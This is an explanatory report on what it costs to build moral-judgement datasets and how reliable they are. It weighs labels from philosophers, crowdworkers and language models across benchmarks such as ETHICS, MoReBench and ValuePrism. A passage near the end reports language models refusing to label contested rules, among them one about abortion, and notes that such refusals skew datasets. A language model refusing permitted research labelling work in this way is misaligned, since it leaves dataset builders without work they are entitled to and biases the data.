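These experiments are strong evidence against paying extra for philosophers to get steadier verdicts on trolley-like cases. They are weaker evidence about philosophical work in general, which involves months of writing and criticism from colleagues rather than a short delay on a survey page.

Dataset builders can deal with order effects cheaply by showing the cases in random order, provided that many people judge each case. This is harder when annotators are expensive. If only one philosopher labels each case, the label may partly reflect whichever case they read just before it.

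### Is a philosopher's verdict worth more?

Peter Singer set out the classic argument for moral expertise in *Moral Experts* (1972). He argued that moral philosophers know the concepts, can spot a bad argument, and have time to collect facts and think, so all else being equal, they should reach sound conclusions more often than people without these advantages.

*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) supports this with a comparison to mathematics. A system that perfectly predicted people's answers to maths questions would repeat their common mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes a number smaller. A model trained on popular moral verdicts could likewise learn popular moral mistakes. Builders who want normative labels therefore have a reason to look for annotators who make fewer moral mistakes.

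It is hard to find out who makes fewer mistakes because, as Talat and colleagues argued, nobody can check a moral verdict the way they can check a guess at an ox's weight. If pushing the man off the footbridge is either right or wrong, at least 28% of the philosophers who took a side are mistaken, and we can't tell from the survey which ones. Philosophers could still be more reliable than other people, as doctors who disagree about a hard diagnosis still know more than their patients, but doctors can eventually compare a diagnosis with what happens to the patient.

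In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar argue that many moral questions have no single correct answer, because reasonable people can disagree about them. They reviewed 69 studies of language models' ethical competence and found that 52 compared the models' verdicts with a reference answer, while only ten assessed whether a verdict was reasonable. If they are right, reference answers written by experts cost more than crowdsourced ones but have much the same problem.

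How much a builder should pay therefore depends on what the label is for. For descriptive labels, philosophers are the wrong sample unless the builder wants to know what philosophers think. For normative labels, the earlier example of three crowdworkers whose majority is right 78% of the time gives a rough threshold. At a minute each, the three cost 90 cents in total. A philosopher paid $40 an hour costs 67 cents for the same minute, so would be better value if right at least 78% of the time. That level may be reachable, but nobody has an answer key that could settle whether philosophers reach it on contested cases.

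Philosophers' reasons can be useful even to readers who don't trust their verdicts. Given the reasons, readers can check whether the argument missed an affected person or assumed a false fact, instead of only accepting or rejecting the verdict "wrong".

### Do philosophers give better reasons?

Kilov and colleagues tested this by giving people and language models five tasks for each of a set of situations: identify the morally relevant features, weigh them, explain why they mattered, reach an overall judgement, and say what further information would help. Members of the public then compared pairs of responses and picked the better one on each task.

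The first experiment used 12 situations from existing datasets, including Moral Stories, and 590 assessors. All six models did at least as well as people without philosophical training. GPT-4o, the best at spotting relevant features, would win about 58% of comparisons with the human responses.

For the second experiment, the team used 12 new situations without morally loaded wording, so respondents had to separate what mattered from irrelevant detail. They added responses from professional philosophers and recruited 586 assessors. This time, three of the models were worse than ordinary people at identifying the relevant features, and two were worse at weighing them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet would win only about 41% of comparisons on identifying features. Gemini 1.5 Flash was better than ordinary people at noticing missing information. All six models are now old, so the results are weak evidence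 about current ones.

The philosophers did not do significantly better than ordinary people on any of the five tasks. Their largest lead was in drawing a clear conclusion, where they would win about 52% of comparisons, well within what chance could produce. A large advantage would probably have shown up, because in the same experiment a model that would lose about 53% of comparisons was significantly worse than ordinary people.

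#### Reasons to doubt the result

The comparison was somewhat unfair to the philosophers. Twelve philosophers and 22 ordinary people each responded to three situations, and the team used each group's best response to each situation. For each one, the team could choose from three responses by philosophers but five or six by members of the public. The public's selected responses matched the philosophers', but this doesn't show that the average member of the public reasons as well as a philosopher.

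This selection also costs money. Hiring a member of the public through Prolific costs $16 an hour, based on the platform's recommended minimum of $12 plus its academic fee. If everyone takes equally long, collecting five or six of these responses costs about three-quarters as much as collecting three from philosophers at $40 an hour. Somebody must then read the responses and choose the best, which the researchers did themselves in this study.

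The assessors were members of the public too. In a typical comparison, about 73% of them agreed on the better response, but if eight people chose at random, the majority would average 64%. The assessors may also have preferred clear writing to careful argument. They are the right people to judge whether ordinary users would find the advice convincing, but other philosophers would be better judges of whether the reasoning is sound, though they might favour their profession's style.

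### MoReBench: criteria instead of verdicts

The largest dataset in this group, *MoReBench* (2025), avoids the problem of contested verdicts by having philosophers write marking criteria. For this benchmark of moral reasoning, 53 experts wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 scenarios. About 64% of the experts had a doctorate, and the rest had a master's or bachelor's degree and relevant professional experience.

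The scenarios average 195 words, much longer than a typical ETHICS example. In one, the leader of a Himalayan expedition notices that a climber has early signs of altitude sickness, just as the team is about to collect research data it can't get again that season. The expert lists at least 20 things that a good response should do or avoid, such as identifying everyone affected, but doesn't say whether to turn back. They give each item a weight from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important). Another expert then reviews and edits the list, and the research team checks it.

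The MoReBench team say that they paid experts "well above local minimum wage", which in the United States could be almost any rate above $7.25 an hour, so the cost has to be estimated. If each criterion took two to five minutes to write, each review took half an hour, and everyone earned $40 an hour, each scenario would have cost $51 to $97. The whole set would have cost $51,000 to $97,000, or $2.20 to $4.20 per criterion, excluding recruitment and the research team's time. This total is roughly one to two times the grant for ETHICS, for fewer than one-hundredth as many examples.

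#### Agreement on the criteria

Philosophers agree much more on whether a response meets a criterion than the trolley results might suggest. Two experts graded responses from three language models to 100 of the scenarios, and their Cohen's kappa was 0.75. Agreeing that an essay mentions the climber's safety is easier than agreeing on how much his safety should count. The weights still depend on the writer's and reviewer's judgement.

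The MoReBench team also checked whether the criteria favoured one side of a dilemma. For 30 scenarios, one group of experts wrote good arguments for one conclusion and another group wrote good arguments for the opposite conclusion. The two sets of arguments averaged 0.53 and 0.55 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so the criteria showed no clear bias. With only 30 scenarios, the test could have missed a small bias.

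Those scores are low for work that experts wrote to be good, probably because an essay of about 500 words can't cover 23 separate points and a good writer leaves some out on purpose. A low score on MoReBench is therefore poor evidence of bad moral reasoning by a model or a person.

#### Faults in the expert criteria

In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) make a similar criticism. They had language models write criteria for the same scenarios. Lists from three leading models covered 84% to 89% of the content of the philosophers' lists, whereas the models' ordinary essays had scored only 68% to 72% against those lists. Even on the 100 scenarios where the philosophers seemed to have the most unique points, the models raised more than twice as many.

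The coverage figures are less impressive than they look, because Llama 3.1 8B, a small and dated model, covered 86% of the philosophers' points, more than the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. Either most of those points would appear in any long list, or the automated judge counted loose matches. More points aren't necessarily better either, since some considerations barely matter.

Zhu and Lazar's other finding suggests that expert work can need substantial checking. They judged that 44% of the philosophers' lists broke the benchmark's own rule on how general criteria should be, even though a second expert and the research team had already reviewed them. Rewriting the lists to follow the rule raised the models' scores by an average of 18 points. Reviewers with the right background aren't cheap. A notice on OpenTrain for someone to lead quality checks on philosophy data offers up to $65 an hour.

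### Smaller roles for ethicists

Teams with less money have used ethicists for only part of the work. For *Moral Compass*, a dataset presented at a 2025 conference, Aijaz, Batra and colleagues worked with ethicists to choose the features each entry should record, including how severe and lasting the consequences are, what the person intended, and which ethical principles the action upheld or violated. The team then took 13,576 cases from 28 Reddit forums and had a language model fill in the features.

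This arrangement spreads the ethicists' time over many cases. If eight ethicists had each spent 20 hours on the design at $40 an hour, their work would have cost $6,400, or 47 cents per case. With ten times as many cases, the same work would have cost less than 5 cents per case.

Checking the results doesn't get cheaper in the same way. Eight ethicists reviewed the model's work on only 32 cases, 0.2% of the total, and Aijaz and colleagues call manual evaluation "time-consuming and expensive". At five minutes a case, one ethicist paid $40 an hour could have checked the whole dataset for about $45,000. The ethicists broadly agreed with the model, but they were rating its answers, which is an easier test than comparing those answers with ones the ethicists had written independently.

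The categories are open to dispute even though ethicists helped. Aijaz and colleagues use intentions to represent deontology and principles to represent virtue ethics, whereas many philosophers would connect principles with deontology and character with virtue. A questionable choice at this stage affects all 13,576 entries, so it might be worth paying a few more philosophers to criticise the scheme before using it.

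Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *EALM*, used 25 annotators who had taken ethics courses to label a dataset called MP-ETHICS. The courses made them better informed than most crowdworkers, but not necessarily philosophers. They judged texts from ChatGPT as acceptable or unacceptable under each of five ethical concepts, such as justice and virtue. Yu and colleagues collected at least 20 votes on each text and kept the texts with at least 90% agreement.

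At a graduate rate of $20 an hour and a minute per vote, twenty votes would cost $6.67 per text before any discards, about 16 times the cost of an ETHICS example. The agreement rule then removes the cases on which training might have helped most. If the annotators were as divided as philosophers are, the switch case would pass a 20-vote test about 31% of the time and the footbridge case about 5%. Most of the remaining texts are like the one in the public sample about a scientist who manipulated data, whose conduct was unacceptable under all five concepts, and five crowdworkers could probably have reached the same verdict.

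### Design work or bulk labelling

People often suggest that philosophers should design categories, write hard cases and give reasons, and leave bulk labelling to others. Only the suggestion about labelling is well supported. Philosophers' verdicts on hard cases are divided and no more stable than other people's, and crowd workers' labels are usually good enough on easy cases. Paying a philosopher 67 cents per verdict is affordable but seldom a good use of money.

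The evidence that philosophers are *better* than others at the remaining work is much weaker. MoReBench shows that they can write criteria that other experts apply consistently, but it did not compare them with lay writers. The one direct comparison of reasons, by Kilov and colleagues, found no advantage for philosophers. Companies' hiring is some evidence that they do have one. In the notices above, companies mostly ask for difficult questions, worked solutions and corrections, and Observer describes philosophers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind who work on how models should behave. According to The Week's *Why AI firms are turning to philosophers*, Sam Altman has claimed that OpenAI used "hundreds of moral philosophers" when designing rules for ChatGPT. But companies may also hire philosophers for their reputation, and The Week reports that some critics suspect "ethics-washing".

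Cost is a better reason to have philosophers work on design rather than labelling. Unlike a mistake in a single label, a mistake in a category or an instruction affects every entry, so it can be worth spending hundreds of dollars to avoid one, even if a philosopher is only slightly more likely to notice it.

A direct test would be fairly cheap. Three philosophers and three members of the public could each write a list of criteria for each of the same 30 dilemmas, and other philosophers and members of the public could compare the lists without knowing who wrote them. At two hours a list, the writing would cost about $7,200 for the philosophers and $2,900 for the members of the public.

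## Tests of language models as a cheaper source of moral labels

A current language model can give a one-word moral verdict for about 0.04 cents, less than a hundredth of the price of a crowdworker's label. Models tend to match human verdicts when people agree with each other and do much worse when people are divided, so the cheap labels are most trustworthy on the cases that crowdworkers already handle well.

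### The price of a model label

Developers charge for their models by the *token*, a word or part of a word. ASCII.jp reported in September 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5.5, a model from Anthropic, costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Mistral AI's October 2026 prices for Mistral Large 4 are $1.36 and $4.18. If the instructions and a one-sentence situation take 150 tokens and the answer takes ten, a verdict from Claude Sonnet 5.5 costs 0.03 cents for input and 0.01 cents for output.

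The table applies these reported prices to three tasks. The token counts are assumptions, and the human prices are the earlier estimates.

| Task | Tokens in / out | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Mistral Large 4 | Human price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-word verdict on a one-sentence situation | 150 / 10 | 0.04 cents | 0.02 cents | 5 cents (crowdworker, ten seconds) |
| Verdict on the same situation after some reasoning | 150 / 1,000 | 1.03 cents | 0.44 cents | 67 cents (philosopher, one minute) |
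| Verdict and short reason on a 400-word dilemma | 650 / 100 | 0.23 cents | 0.13 cents | 49 cents (crowdworker, reading time only) |

At 0.04 cents each, the 0.7 million judgements behind ETHICS would cost $280, compared with the $23,000 estimated earlier for relabelling by people.

Actual spending supports these estimates. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2026) reports a total cost of $1,256.53 for experiments in which ten models gave verdicts and reasons on moral dilemmas. If each model answered once for each of the dataset's 51,776 human judgements, each verdict cost at most 0.24 cents, since the total also covered other runs.

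These prices exclude the cost of checking the quality of the labels. Collecting five crowd labels for each of 1,000 situations, at 5.3 cents per label, would cost $265, nearly as much as all 0.7 million model labels.

### Do models notice what annotators notice?

The largest test, reported in *Beyond Human Judgment*, concerns moral foundations rather than verdicts. Skorski and Landowska sent over a million queries to Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick and compared the answers with more than 250,000 human annotations from the Twitter, Reddit and news corpora described earlier.

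The main measure is *balanced accuracy*, which averages how often an annotator marks a foundation that is present and how often they leave it unmarked when it is absent. The models usually ranked in the top quarter of annotators. On average, they missed 19% of the texts that expressed a foundation, while people missed 53%. They also wrongly marked a foundation in 16% of the texts that lacked it, compared with 10% for people.

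The rankings on the Reddit comments compare the models with only six human annotators. On the simpler question of whether a comment had any moral content, DeepSeek-V3 scored 68% and Llama 4 Maverick 62%, both below the human average of 75%.

A bigger problem is that Skorski and Landowska included each language model as one more annotator when they estimated the true labels, so the model's answers helped determine what counted as correct. The news segments averaged only 1.3 human annotations each, so the model supplied over 40% of the evidence. People's answers also contributed, but an annotator who labels every text probably influences the estimate more than one who labels a hundred.

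The researchers also asked an independent expert to review posts in which the models had found much more moral content than the annotators had. The expert sided with the models in most cases. This is some evidence that annotators miss moral content, but it comes from one expert and a selected set of posts, and some of the models' answers are debatable. In one Reddit comment, the writer calls a therapist's conduct "immoral and extremely disrespectful". Claude marked all five foundations, and justified sanctity on the grounds that confidentiality is sacred. The annotators marked none, but they had a category called *thin morality* for moral judgements that don't clearly involve a particular foundation, and may have used that instead.

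### How the same model can look good and bad

The same researchers had reached the opposite conclusion shortly before. *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* (Skórski and Landowska, 2025) found that models missed a large share of moral content. One important difference was how the papers defined a correct label. In the earlier paper, a text counted as expressing a foundation if even one annotator had marked that foundation. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 missed each foundation in the Reddit comments.

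| Foundation | Missed, if one annotator's mark is enough | Missed, if the truth is estimated from all annotations |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 32% | 5% |
| Fairness | 49% | 12% |
| Loyalty | 54% | 9% |
| Authority | 57% | 17% |
| Sanctity | 70% | 8% |

The prompts may also have differed, but an invented example shows that the definition of a correct label can produce most of this gap by itself. Suppose three annotators read each of 100 comments. At least two mark care in 10 comments, only one does in 20, and none do in 70. A model marks care in 9 of the 10, 5 of the 20 and 7 of the 70.

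| | Care is present if anyone marked it | Care is present if most marked it |
|---|---|---|
| Comments that express care | 30 | 10 |
| Missed by the model | 53% | 10% |
| False alarms | 10% | 13% |
| Balanced accuracy | 68% | 88% |
| F1 | 0.55 | 0.58 |

The model's answers are the same in both columns, but it misses more than half of the comments that express care under one definition and a tenth under the other.

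The choice of metric also affects how good the results in the right-hand column look, since a balanced accuracy of 88% sounds excellent and an F1 of 0.58 sounds mediocre. The 12 false alarms out of 90 are a small error rate, so they barely lower balanced accuracy, but they reduce F1 sharply because they outnumber the nine comments that the model marked correctly.

This helps explain the poor results in the revised version of the 2022 paper *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus*. Trager, Ziabari and colleagues scored models by F1 and counted a foundation as present if at least half of the annotators had marked it. On care, the best prompted language model scored 0.44, a language model fine-tuned on human labels scored 0.54, and BERT, an older and much smaller classifier also fine-tuned on human labels, scored 0.62. On purity, their name for sanctity, the scores were 0.21, 0.31 and 0.51, in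 the same order. Annotators had found purity in only 2% of the comments, so even a low rate of false positives would pull F1 down.

Trager and colleagues also used much weaker language models, with about 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) compared with DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion. Their results are therefore weak evidence of how a large current model would compare with BERT.

BERT had another advantage because the same five students labelled both its training data and its test data, so it could learn their habits as well as the moral content. When Trager and colleagues trained BERT on the Twitter corpus and tested it on Reddit, its score on care fell to 0.43, about the same as the best prompted model. It still scored higher than the best prompted model on purity, at 0.34. The results in *The Moral Gap* are similar. On care in the Reddit comments, a classifier trained on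 Reddit labels scored 0.71, one trained on Twitter labels scored 0.62, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.61.

A builder who already has human labels for the same kind of text should therefore probably train a classifier on them. The choice is harder if the builder has to buy the labels first. At the earlier estimate of 11.9 cents each, the Reddit corpus's 61,226 annotations would cost about $7,300. Claude Sonnet 5.5 could label the corpus's 17,885 comments for about $16, assuming 200 input tokens and 50 output tokens per comment.

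Content filters may leave some texts without a model label. In additional experiments by Skorski and Landowska, Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service rejected about 10% of the Twitter data as abusive or sexual, although the models in their main results refused less than 1%. Abusive tweets often have moral content, so such filters could bias a dataset as well as shrink it.

### Dilemmas that divide people

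To test actual verdicts, Russo and colleagues collected 22,451 posts from "Am I the Asshole" and had a language model rewrite them without the forum's usual phrasing, so that the models they tested could not simply recall the forum's answers. They kept the 1,618 dilemmas that no longer resembled forum posts. In one, a woman tells off her 16-year-old sister, a cashier she supervises, for breaking store rules.

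The researchers asked each model for a verdict as many times as there were human judgements, about 32 per dilemma. Their measure of match is the gap between the two shares:

**gap = | share of people who said "acceptable" − share of the model's answers that said "acceptable" |**

If 60% of people found an action acceptable and the model said so 95% of the time, the gap is 35 percentage points.

OpenAI's models had the smallest average gap of any single family, about 25 points. Mixing answers from all ten models reduced the gap to 22. The models did well when at least 90% of people agreed. On the most divided dilemmas, the gap rose to about 34 points for OpenAI's models and 30 for the mixture, because the models often gave the same verdict nearly every time.

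Two crude programs provide baselines for these numbers. Because the dilemmas are spread evenly from a 50–50 split to full agreement, a program that always gave the majority verdict would have an average gap of about 25 points, as would one that said "acceptable" exactly half the time. The models did much better than the second program on clear cases, which takes some knowledge of what people think. But on the most divided dilemmas, where at most 60% of people agreed, the second program would be off by no more than ten points.

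Part of the gap could come from the rewriting, since the forum's readers had judged the original posts. Russo and colleagues checked this by asking one group factual questions about the originals and another group the same questions about the rewrites. Readers of the rewrites gave the other group's most common answer 86% to 92% of the time, so the rewrites kept most but not all of the facts.

Asking a model to answer as a person of a particular age and gender did not make it match people's judgements better than OpenAI's models did without such instructions. Giving the models lists of values, such as honesty or family, worked better. The values were drawn at random according to how often people had mentioned each one when discussing similar topics. This cut the average gap between the models' and people's judgements from 22 points to 8, and to 11 on 300 new dilemmas. More varied answers alone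 would not explain the improvement, since they might help on dilemmas that divide people but would have made the match worse on clear ones. The method still depended on human evidence, because the researchers took the values from thousands of people's written reasons.

The models in this study date from 2024 and early 2025. Newer ones may do better, but a builder can't assume that a more capable model will be closer to the public's answers. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) compared models with a nationally representative sample of Americans on 116 short moral scenarios, and found that each developer's larger and more capable models were further from the Americans' answers than its smaller ones.

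### Getting labels without any human labels

In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) tried to get moral labels from models trained to predict text but not to act as assistants. They used Internal Coherence Maximization, a method that looks for a set of labels that fit together.

The program first puts every item in the same form, such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice", followed by a choice between true and false. It gives a few items random labels, then picks another item and proposes a label for it. If two labels contradict each other, for instance by ranking A above B and also B above A, the program looks for a consistent pair. It then scores the whole set:

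**score = sum of log P(each label, given its text and all the other labels) − penalty for contradictions**

The sum is high when the model can predict each label from the others. The program keeps any change that raises the score. It occasionally keeps one that lowers the score, so that the search doesn't get stuck on an early mistake. After many rounds, the researchers can fine-tune the model on the final labels.

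Alizadeh and colleagues tested this with four models on 2,024 yes/no entries from the Norm Bank. Every model's labels were at least 81% accurate, about as good as the results of fine-tuning on human labels. On ETHICS, they used 1,024 examples from each of four tasks. Mistral 7B, a small model, rose from 67% to 96% on commonsense morality. The gains were much smaller on utilitarianism, where guessing would score about 50% and Llama 3.1 8B rose only from 52% to 60%.

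Fine-tuning on human labels still beat the method's raw labels on ETHICS, but a further round of fine-tuning on the model's own labels closed the gap on most tasks. The method also takes a lot of computing, so the team used samples totalling about 6,000 items instead of the full datasets.

These results are impressive for a method that uses no human labels, but human labels were still needed to measure its accuracy, which is the share of its labels that match those in the dataset. Without them, the 96% and 60% results would have looked equally coherent. Labels can also be coherent but track the wrong property, such as whether a statement sounds polite. Alizadeh and colleagues say that human oversight "remains essential" for checking the results, and that the method seems to work only for concepts the model already represents clearly.

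The models' training text may also have included some of the test answers, because ETHICS and the sources of the Norm Bank were public years before these models came out. A test on newly written situations would settle this, but someone would have to pay people to label them.

### ValuePrism: written by a model, checked by people

For the earlier *Value Kaleidoscope*, Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues (2023) had a model write the entries and people check them. They took 31,000 situations from queries the public had typed into the Delphi demonstration. OpenAI's GPT-4 then listed the values, rights and duties that bear on each situation, and whether each one supports or opposes the action. For telling a lie to protect a friend's feelings, the value of honesty opposes the lie and the friend's well-being supports it. The resulting dataset, ValuePrism, has 218,000 entries.

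Crowdworkers on Mechanical Turk checked a tenth of the dataset. All three annotators judged the entry good in 91% of cases, and all three agreed with GPT-4 about support or opposition in 87%. At the earlier estimate of 7.5 cents for a 15-second judgement, checking the sample cost about $4,900, and checking the whole dataset would have cost about $49,000. Writing the whole dataset today at Claude Sonnet 5.5's price would cost about $190, or about 1/25 of the cost of checking the sample, assuming 500 input and 500 output tokens for each situation.

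The approval rate is good evidence that few entries are absurd, but weaker evidence that the lists are complete. Crowdworkers could add missing values but did so only 0.35% of the time, and people paid by the task have little reason to fill in an extra box. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that the data may be limited to the values of majority groups. They asked 613 people from varied backgrounds whether they agreed with a sample of the entries and found no significant differences between groups, but all of them lived in the United States.

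### Do model labels add any evidence?

One objection to all of these methods is that they are circular. A model learns what people think from their writing and, often, from their labels. When it labels a new situation, it extrapolates from those judgements without anyone new considering the case, so a hundred answers from one model should not be counted as the judgements of a hundred people. If the original annotators shared a prejudice, the model may repeat it in a million new examples, and training another model on those examples makes the prejudice look better supported than it is.

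Sorensen and colleagues trained a smaller model on ValuePrism to predict which values are relevant to a situation. They point out that this training actually taught it to predict whether GPT-4 would have listed a value. When they asked 18 people about each of 700 entries, the model's relevance scores correlated at only 0.25 to 0.31 with the share who found the entry relevant.

Predictions can be useful without being new evidence if someone measures how often they are wrong. Suppose a dataset builder wants to know how many of 10,000 situations people would call wrong. The builder has the model label all 10,000 for $4 and pays people to label a random 500. The builder then corrects the model's total using the average difference between its labels and the human ones on those 500, which gives an unbiased estimate.

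How much this helps depends on how well the model matches people. If it agrees with them 90% of the time and errs equally in both directions, the difference between its labels and theirs has a variance of 0.10 per item, compared with 0.21 (0.3 × 0.7) for the human labels alone. The 500 human labels then give as precise an estimate as about 1,050 would without the model. The 550 labels saved are worth $29 at crowd prices, or about $370 at a philosopher's rate of 67 cents per label. If the model agrees with people only 70% of the time, the variance rises to 0.30, and the builder would get a more precise estimate from the 500 human labels alone.

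This answers the objection for totals and averages, but not for individual situations. The correction shows how often the model is wrong without showing which of its labels are wrong. Results from Russo and colleagues suggest that the errors are concentrated in cases where people disagree.

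## Rare and contested situations: what the datasets leave out and what including them would cost

Moral-judgement datasets contain few contested situations mainly because their builders chose to leave them out, and few rare ones because the forums and crowdworkers that supply the texts seldom produce them. Filling either gap deliberately costs less than it might seem. Measuring how opinion divides on one contested situation takes about 96 people and costs $5 to $29 at crowdworker rates. Finding a situation that occurs once in 10,000 texts by reading texts at random costs about $500, but paying someone to write a similar one costs a few dollars.

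### What the builders excluded, and why

Hendrycks and colleagues avoided divisive topics in ETHICS, such as mercy killing and capital punishment, because they didn't want to test models on ambiguous dilemmas. For the short commonsense texts, they asked each worker for one action that was clearly wrong and another that was not. They also assumed ordinary circumstances, so "I broke into a building" counts as wrong, although a firefighter might do it to save someone's life. This makes the labels cleaner but removes the unusual cases in which a normally wrong action is right.

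Emelin and colleagues likewise left controversial norms out of Moral Stories. The format almost requires this, because each story needs one action that follows the norm and one that breaks it. If half of all readers rejected the norm, readers would disagree about which action was moral.

Forbes and colleagues were more permissive in Social Chemistry 101. They used keywords to filter out the worst posts from a confessions forum. Workers could mark a situation as dark, disturbing or controversial, and either decline to write rules for it or continue. The finished dataset contains rules such as "It's okay to have an abortion". Letting people skip descriptions of suicide or abuse is reasonable, but the dataset probably has fewer rules about these subjects as a result.

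These exclusions were design choices, and a larger grant would not have reversed them. A lack of money more likely explains other gaps. Most rules in Social Chemistry 101 have only one person's breakdown, and ETHICS draws on English speakers in the United States, Canada and Great Britain. Hendrycks and colleagues call covering more languages and countries an important problem for future work.

Most of the Commonsense Norm Bank's entries come from these three datasets, so a topic excluded from all three is likely to be missing there too.

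### What an agreement rule removes

Besides avoiding divisive topics, Hendrycks and colleagues discarded items on which relabellers disagreed. For justice, deontology and the short commonsense texts, they kept an item if at least four of five workers agreed. For virtue, all three workers had to agree. They kept long forum posts only if there were at least 100 votes and at least 95% of them agreed.

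Suppose that a share *p* of the population holds the majority view on a situation, and that five randomly chosen people judge it independently. The chance that at least four of them agree is:

**p⁵ + 5p⁴(1 − p) + (1 − p)⁵ + 5(1 − p)⁴p**

The first two terms cover agreement on the majority's verdict, and the last two cover agreement on the minority's. The table gives the results of this calculation for all three rules.

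| Split of opinion | Survives 4 of 5 | Survives 3 of 3 | Survives 95 of 100 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95–5 | 98% | 86% | 62% |
| 80–20 | 74% | 52% | less than 0.01% |
| 70–30 | 56% | 37% | practically never |
| 50–50 | 38% | 25% | practically never |

The 4-of-5 rule is a weak filter. More than a third of the situations that divide people evenly pass it, and chance decides their labels. Among situations that split people 70–30 and pass, about one in 18 gets the minority's label. If four workers had to agree with the writer's own label, and not just with each other, 19% of evenly divided situations would pass.

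Suppose that, in a set of 1,000 situations, opinion splits 95–5 on 800, 70–30 on 150 and 50–50 on 50. The rule keeps about 885 of them, and the contested share falls from 20% to 12%. About 100 contested situations remain in the dataset, and a user who sees only the final labels can't tell them from the clear ones. The instruction to write clear-cut cases probably did more than relabelling to keep contested situations out of ETHICS.

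The forum rule is much stricter, mostly because it uses so many votes. Those votes are also less independent than the calculation assumes. Hendrycks and colleagues counted the upvotes on each comment that gave a verdict, so people were voting on judgements they had just read.

### The price of one contested situation

A builder who wants to keep a contested situation needs to record the split of opinion instead of a single label. The number of randomly chosen people needed to estimate a split near 50–50, at the usual 95% confidence level, is:

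**n = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ m²**

Here *m* is the margin of error. For a margin of ten percentage points, *n* is 96, about as many labels as a builder would buy to have five workers judge each of 19 situations. The costs below use the earlier estimates of 5.3 cents for a label that takes 12 seconds and 30 cents for one that takes a minute.

| Margin of error | People needed | Cost with quick labels | Cost with one-minute labels |
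|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 24 | $1.28 | $7.20 |
| 10 points | 96 | $5.12 | $28.80 |
| 5 points | 384 | $20.48 | $115.20 |

One thousand contested situations with a ten-point margin would therefore cost about $5,100 with quick labels, less than a tenth of the ETHICS grant. One-minute labels would cost $28,800, about half the grant, but the longer time seems more suitable for a question about mercy killing.

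Comparing two groups, such as older and younger people, costs more because it requires more participants. A builder needs about 192 people from each group, or 384 in total, to estimate the difference between the groups to within ten points.

### Fifty opinions on 400 rules

Forbes and colleagues paid for this depth on a small part of Social Chemistry 101. They had 50 workers annotate each of 400 rules, 100 from each of their four sources of situations. At the earlier estimate of 30 to 60 cents per breakdown, these 20,000 breakdowns cost $6,000 to $12,000, or $15 to $30 per rule.

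Workers who were women, lived in cities, had larger households or lived in Democratic-leaning states tended to estimate higher public agreement with a judgement. So did more educated workers, to a smaller degree. All the differences were modest. The largest regression coefficient was 0.10 for a one-standard-deviation change in the worker's characteristic.

These results concern the workers' guesses about public opinion, not their own votes. When labelling how good or bad an action is, workers had to record the judgement already in the rule, even if they disagreed with it. The same money could have bought direct votes, which would be more useful for estimating a split.

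*How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the 400 rules using demographic details from the dataset's creators. The 50 workers on each rule came from a pool of only 100. On the five-point question about public agreement, the workers agreed with each other slightly less than chance would predict (alpha = −0.032).

The result suggests that one worker's estimate, which is all that most rules have, is a poor guide to *which* rules are controversial. It doesn't mean that the workers clicked at random, since alpha can be close to zero despite considerable raw agreement when most answers are alike.

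The pool was also too small to represent minorities. It had 11 people aged 50 or over and two who identified only as Black. On average, between five and six older workers judged each rule, so the margin of error for that age group is about 42 points. Fifty workers are enough for a rough overall estimate, but a builder who cares about particular groups has to recruit them deliberately.

#### Whose estimates the models matched

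Galarnyk and colleagues then asked 11 language models the same question and measured how far each model's answer was from the most common answer in each demographic group. They conclude that the models are closest to younger people with higher incomes. The evidence on age is fairly consistent, since nine of the models were closest to people aged 18 to 29 and the other two to people in their thirties.

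The evidence on income is weaker. Eight models were closest to people earning $75,000 to $100,000, a group of only 15 workers. The other three were closest to those earning under $30,000, and none was closest to those earning more than $100,000. The researchers also acknowledge as a limitation that they reduced each group's answers to the most common one, which discards much of the information that 50 annotations provide.

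Models used to label contested situations may refuse to answer for some of them. With the simplest prompt, Llama 3.1 8B refused to answer for 20 of the 400 rules and Llama 3.1 405B for nine, including the one about abortion. The other nine models refused two in total. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may refuse less. But even a 2% refusal rate could leave a serious gap if the refusals are concentrated on contested subjects.

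### Evenly divided cases from a forum

Hendrycks and colleagues included some contested situations in a separate part of ETHICS. They collected about 1,000 long forum posts where each side received between 40% and 60% of the votes, and released them without a "wrong" or "not wrong" label. They wanted to test whether a model could recognise that people disagree.

The forum made it unnecessary to pay 96 people to read each of 1,000 posts. At the earlier estimate of 49 cents per reading, that would have cost about $47,000, nearly as much as the whole grant.

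The team tested whether three models were more uncertain about the divided posts than about the clear ones. It used AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen divided post gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen clear one. Guessing would give 50%. ALBERT-xxlarge scored 56%, BERT-large 58% and RoBERTa-large 69%.

These models date from 2018 to 2020 and had trouble with long texts, so their scores don't rule out the method today. But ALBERT had the best average score across the ordinary ETHICS tests and the worst score here, which shows that high accuracy on clear cases doesn't guarantee that a model can spot cases that divide people.

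### Judgements from other countries

ETHICS also offers some evidence about differences between countries. When workers in India relabelled the short commonsense examples in the test set, their majority verdict matched the existing label 93.9% of the time. Hendrycks and colleagues suspect that many of the mismatches came from idioms and misunderstandings, and that only a small fraction came from cultural differences.

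That may be true, but the 93.9% agreement partly reflects which items the Indian workers saw. The examples were meant to be clear-cut and had already passed an agreement check. Agreement would probably be lower on arranged marriage or adult children's duties to their parents. Majority voting also hides any disagreement among the Indian workers.

The much larger *D3CODE* project (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) had 4,309 people in 21 countries rate the offensiveness of online comments that were likely to divide people. Offensiveness isn't the same as wrongness, so the ratings are only indirect evidence about moral verdicts, but the same design would work for collecting those verdicts.

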